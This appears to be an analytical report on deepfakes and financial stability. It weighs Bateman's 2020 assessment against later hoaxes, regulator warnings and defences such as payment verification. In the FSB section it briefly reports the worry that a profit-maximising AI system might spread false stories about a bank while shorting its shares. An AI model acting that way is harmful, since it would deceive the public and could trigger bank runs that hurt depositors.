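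The study is better evidence that fabricated media worries people than that it would cause a bank run. People often don't do what they tell pollsters they would, and most users scroll past adverts that a survey would make them read. In a real attack, the bank would also issue a denial, and some customers would remember that the state insures their deposits. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the financial technology company Revolut, told Reuters that such an attack was unlikely but possible.

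### Why Bateman saw no threat to stable economies

Bateman concluded that none of the ten scenarios seriously threatened the global financial system or the national markets of healthy, mature economies. One main reason was that misinformation had rarely affected whole markets in recent decades, and when it did, the swings were limited and short. To threaten stability, synthetic media would have to be "orders of magnitude" more powerful than older methods, and he saw no reason yet to expect that. The other main reason was that many separate frauds would not add up to an economic crisis. Advanced economies already withstand a great deal of financial crime, and losses from synthetic media would have to exceed those from most of that crime to noticeably affect the wider economy.

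The argument from rarity is weaker than it looks. If hoaxes like the one in 2013 happened at random, once every three years on average, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seven years passing without one. The quiet period up to 2020 is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare. They may also have been rare because few people tried them. The 2013 hoax required someone to break into a news agency's account, whereas anyone can now make a convincing picture. More attempts might produce more successes, although traders might also learn from them to wait for confirmation.

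The events of April 2025 also show that market conditions can produce much of the effect Bateman expected from a more powerful tool. Yet they are the best evidence for his conclusion, because they show that a large price movement does not by itself threaten financial stability. Trillions of dollars in share value appeared and disappeared within about half an hour, but the market kept working and ended the day almost unchanged.

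His second argument works for fraud but not for bank runs. A bank lends out or invests most of the money it receives, so it cannot repay all its depositors at once. If enough of them believe a false rumour and withdraw their money, the bank may have to sell assets quickly at low prices, and the losses can make a sound bank fail. Even a customer who knows the rumour is false has reason to withdraw her money if she thinks others believe it. When a hoax moves share prices, the error tends to be short-lived because traders can profit by correcting it. But a run can get worse as it goes on, so the damage may be far greater than what the forger spent or gained.

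Bateman partly answers this by treating bank runs separately and saying they are likely only when banks are already weak. Healthy economies also have other protections. Deposit insurance gives most households little reason to run, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. These protections support his verdict better than the small total of fraud losses does, though they are less reassuring for companies with large uninsured deposits.

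Bateman made two exceptions to the verdict. Emerging markets with fragile economies and distrusted institutions already struggle with financial rumours, and synthetic media could make those rumours worse. Rich countries in a financial crisis could also be vulnerable, because a fake recording about a struggling bank would confirm what people already feared. There is little evidence since 2020 on the first exception, because the best-documented hoaxes and studies come from the United States and Britain. The second has some support, since the largest swing came when investors were already frightened.

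Bateman later described a danger that does not depend on anyone believing a fake. Borak, in *Deepfakes have the potential to disrupt financial markets*, quotes him on "the threat of distrust and cynicism", in which people who know deepfakes exist assume that genuine recordings are false. He still thought it extremely unlikely that a deepfake could crash an advanced market, but he said distrust could add to anxiety in a crisis, especially in less developed countries, and might help cause a bank run. The hoaxes of 2023 and 2025 were brief partly because people believed official denials. If depositors thought a central banker's reassuring video might be fake, officials would be less able to stop a panic.

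### How official bodies rank the danger

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries, sounded more worried than Bateman when it warned in November 2024 that generative AI could help people spread disinformation that causes flash crashes or bank runs. It gave fake pictures of withdrawal queues as an example. But it put disinformation under "other vulnerabilities", outside the four it considered most likely to increase systemic risk. Those were dependence on a few AI suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. The only market effect it cited was the brief fall after the Pentagon picture. The two positions are closer than they first appear, because the FSB was describing what could happen, while Bateman was judging how serious the threat was.

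The FSB added two possibilities that Bateman did not consider. Companies increasingly use software to manage their cash, and some of it could move deposits in response to news about a bank before anyone checks whether the news is true. An AI system told to maximise profit might also spread false stories about a bank while betting against its shares, without anyone planning the attack.

British officials have given fabricated media less attention. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats deepfakes mainly as a tool for fraud. It also says they could worsen geopolitical tensions and so increase economic uncertainty, a much less direct route to harm than a bank run. The summary of the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) warned that advanced AI had significantly increased the risks from cyberattacks and operational failures. It did not mention disinformation,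 and it judged that British banks had enough capital and plenty of cash.

The Bank of England's main concern about AI in trading is herding, in which many firms use similar models and so buy or sell at the same time. Its 2025 assessment notes that people the International Monetary Fund consulted about generative AI in capital markets also named herding and market concentration as the top risk. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations that would focus on this behaviour. Herding could also make a hoax more dangerous, because if many funds relied on similar models to read the news, one false headline could lead them all to make the same trade within seconds, before anyone could deny it.

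## What firms and regulators should do, and how soon

Bateman suggests how to organise a response but says he is not offering a detailed policy road map. He observes that in all ten scenarios, someone makes synthetic media and sends it to an audience, a viewer reacts, and the person or institution harmed may then respond. Different people can intervene at each step.

| Point of intervention | Examples of measures | Who would act |
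|---|---|---|
| Production | Ethical rules for AI research; limits on releasing tools | AI researchers, developers and investors |
| Dissemination | Detecting and moderating fakes; blocking false caller numbers | Social media platforms, news outlets, phone, video and email services, police, regulators |
| Viewer response | Public education; staff training and internal controls | Businesses, financial institutions, governments, civil society |
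| Victim response | Building trust in advance; collecting evidence to rebut a forgery | Businesses, financial institutions, central banks, regulators, journalists |

Fewer of these measures help against narrowcast attacks than broadcast ones. When a fraudster uses a cloned voice to request a transfer by phone, the money may be gone before the real executive hears about the call, so preventing the loss depends largely on the employee who answers. Bateman wanted the financial sector to lead a public discussion of these neglected attacks.

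### Three tracks and a list of priorities

Bateman divides the work of financial institutions and regulators into three tracks. Internal action covers what an institution can change on its own, such as staff training or a policy of accepting a customer's voice or face as proof of identity. Industry-wide action means sharing information. Financial firms already warned one another about cyberattacks, and he wanted those warnings to cover synthetic media too. The third track is joint work with technology platforms, AI researchers, journalists, civil society and government. In 2020 the platforms were still deciding how to treat synthetic media, so Bateman wanted financial institutions to explain which schemes worried them most.

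Because money is limited, Bateman advises institutions to concentrate on deepfake voice phishing, fabricated private remarks and synthetic social botnets, each of which appears in several of his scenarios. But an institution's likely losses do not depend on how often a technique appears in imagined scenarios. Voice phishing now has a much stronger record of actual thefts than the other two.

A related trick has embarrassed central bankers. FS-ISAC, an industry group that shares information about cyber threats, reports in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024) that hoaxers used deepfakes of Ukraine's president on calls with the heads of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank. The hoaxers then released clips of what the two had really said. Evidence collected to rebut a forgery doesn't help in such cases, because the remarks are genuine.

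Among broadcast attacks, Bateman prioritises those that worsen an existing crisis. If customers are already angry with a company, fake accounts can blend in with real ones. The company also has less credibility, and its managers have less time to respond. He therefore advises organisations to include synthetic media in their plans for any crisis.

### Why financial deepfakes may be easier to fight

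The debate over political deepfakes had made legal remedies look unpromising. The law protects political speech, and courts move more slowly than election campaigns. Governments and platforms also have to distinguish deception from satire, and political opponents may disagree about who should decide.

Bateman thought these problems were smaller in finance. Almost all his scenarios involve clearly illegal acts, so prosecutors, regulators and victims can take legal action. Victims may recover some money, whereas courts rarely overturn elections. He also expected people to agree more easily about what counts as deception. A platform that bans fake celebrity endorsements, for example, is unlikely to face complaints of censorship. He suggested that finance could move faster on law enforcement and learn from politics about public education.

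Fideuram recovered more than half its money, which supports the point about repayment, but Bateman acknowledges that distant criminals are hard to identify and pursue. He also expects agreement about the truth. That fits fraud better than market hoaxes, which often concern government policy, as the false tariff report of April 2025 did.

### How much to spend, and when

A bank would normally compare the cost of a defence with the losses it would prevent. In 2020 nobody had the data to do this for deepfakes, and Bateman expected good data to come too late. New defences would take a long time to develop, but the same money was also needed for other technology, so he recommended modest measures and monitoring.

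A month later, in his Techdirt article, he urged the financial sector to "start acting now". An institution can follow both pieces of advice by starting immediately with small steps. In the article, he also called deepfakes "far from the biggest" threat of financial deception and repeated several modest proposals from the paper, including staff training and a review of voice and face checks.

The article leaves out the argument that the money might do more good elsewhere. It adds, as a further reason for urgency, that contacts in the financial industry had told Bateman the theft from the British energy firm was not an isolated case.

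Bateman's plan depends on monitoring, but he does not say what evidence should persuade an institution to spend more, which is a serious omission. Monitoring has also proved difficult, as the gaps in the FBI's figures show. An institution waiting for clear evidence could have seen very little of it while voice cloning became cheap.

Some of the available numbers are also weak. In his speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025) said that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years, but his source was Signicat, a company that sells identity checks.

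Firms can more easily justify acting now on simple defences. Barr describes a caller who imitated the chief executive of Ferrari, including his southern Italian accent. The fraud failed when the executive who took the call asked a personal question that only the real chief executive could answer. Such a question costs almost nothing and also works against human mimics, so a firm can justify using it without predicting how common deepfakes will become. The case for waiting is stronger for detection software and new identity systems, which cost more and may soon be out of date.

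FS-ISAC says six in ten executives reported that their firms had no protocols for deepfake risks. Some of those firms may still have had general rules for confirming payments, which would offer some protection.

### What regulators and the industry have done

Regulators and industry groups have since taken steps that fit Bateman's framework, though there is no evidence that his paper prompted them.

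Voice authentication belongs to the internal track, and progress there seems to have been slow. FS-ISAC warned in October 2024 that banks relying on a customer's voice alone were exposed to criminals with voice samples and stolen personal data. It cited a Wall Street Journal reporter who had cloned her own voice in 2023 and fooled her bank. In April 2025, nearly five years after Bateman suggested a review, Barr said identity checks at banks often used voice and might become vulnerable to AI.

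Barr wanted banks to use AI to look for signs that a voice or face was synthetic, and to combine this with other proof of identity. He also pointed out that a bank can check the account receiving a payment as well as the person sending it. That check can work however convincing the voice is. It may delay some legitimate payments, but Barr argued that customers should accept "a little friction".

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a paper on deepfakes on 18 September 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025), the paper covers the threat to biometric authentication (using physical traits such as a face or voice to prove identity) and suggests defences. Another law firm, Linklaters, thought the recommendations set "extremely high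 standards" for financial institutions. They sound more demanding than the modest start Bateman proposed, but by 2025 MAS was responding to a recent surge in cases worldwide.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued an alert about deepfake fraud in November 2024. FinCEN (2024) said banks had been reporting more suspected cases since 2023, often involving false identity documents. Criminals had used such documents to open accounts and launder money from other frauds.

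The alert lists warning signs for bank staff, such as an applicant who keeps claiming technical trouble during a live video check or uses webcam software that can play a recording in place of live video. FinCEN recommends live checks and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. It acknowledges that criminals can sometimes generate convincing answers during a live check.

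This advice belongs to the internal track, but the alert also helps with industry-wide sharing. It asks banks to put the same key term in every report of suspected deepfake fraud, which makes the reports easier to find and compare. FS-ISAC similarly sorted deepfake threats into nine categories so that firms could describe them consistently and identify the most serious ones.

FinCEN's reports may still overstate the role of AI. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image generators and found they could imitate a document's general appearance but not its printing textures and security features. He thinks underground sellers of fake documents mainly use templates and ordinary image editing. Some documents that banks report as deepfakes may therefore be cheapfakes. But his study relied on expert inspection of selected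 examples, and a forgery that an expert would catch may still get past a bank's software.

Other measures involve people outside the financial industry. In 2025, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, MAS and the police issued the *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, which warned the public and told businesses what precautions to take. The advisory is an example of Bateman's third track and aims to change how viewers respond.

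In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to make banks refund consumers who approve a payment because a fraudster has posed as their bank. A bank could recover the cost from an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. The rules would give banks and platforms a financial reason to stop this fraud, but would not cover a company whose employee follows instructions from a clone of the boss's voice.

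Barr also wanted to change incentives, in his case those of criminals. A failed attempt costs a fraudster little, but a successful one can cost a bank a great deal. He called for heavier penalties, more enforcement and faster sharing of fraud data to make attacks more expensive. His reasoning matches Bateman's argument that criminals will use deepfakes only when doing so is profitable.

On dissemination, Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, examines ways to show where media came from, including watermarks that developers can add when a tool produces a picture or recording and labels that platforms can show to users. These could help with a public video but offer little protection against a phone call. FS-ISAC also lists watermark removal as a threat.

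An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude pictures, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban acts mainly at the production stage and is relevant to Bateman's cyber extortion scenario. It is too early to judge its effect. Criminals who already have a copy of such an app can keep using it, though the ban may make the apps harder for other people to find.

### Institutions or detection technology

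In *Pyrite or Panic?* (2025), Gavin Wilde, then a fellow at Carnegie, argues for relying on institutions rather than technology. He accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to distinguish from real recordings, but thinks better institutional safeguards are possible. He also discussed a "less technology-centric approach" in a podcast, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), which covered the long history of faked recordings and what part, if any, deepfakes played in the 2024 elections.

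In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) takes a similarly calm view on philosophical grounds. He argues that deepfakes are less worrying once we recognise how much social norms shape what people learn from recordings, and he points out that people have long manipulated photographs. If people trust a recording partly because they trust whoever made it or vouches for it, they can still have good reason to believe genuine recordings even when forgeries look perfect.

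One institutional safeguard could be a company rule that nobody may send a large payment because of a phone call alone, however familiar the voice. Bateman would probably agree, since he wrote in Techdirt that it would be foolish to expect technology to detect deepfakes reliably, and he recommends training, internal controls and preparation for crises. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a research review, advises organisations to manage the whole process, from the creation of a fake to the response afterwards, rather than depend on a detector.

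Bateman gives technology a larger role than Wilde does. He includes detection among his proposed measures and says that successful efforts will require new technologies. Wilde's approach works better against deepfakes in private phone calls, because a payment rule works even if nobody can tell that the voice is fake. But a platform facing synthetic social botnets needs software to find suspicious accounts, because it cannot investigate millions of them by hand.

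Institutions also need the trust of the people who rely on them. An article in Tech Policy Press also argues that institutions matter more than the ability to detect fakes, but warns that the ones people use to judge truth are eroding. A certificate showing that a video is genuine does little good if viewers distrust whoever issued it. This is a particular problem in the emerging markets that Bateman considered most exposed. A company's payment rules can work without the public's trust, but only if employees feel able to question an order from the boss.
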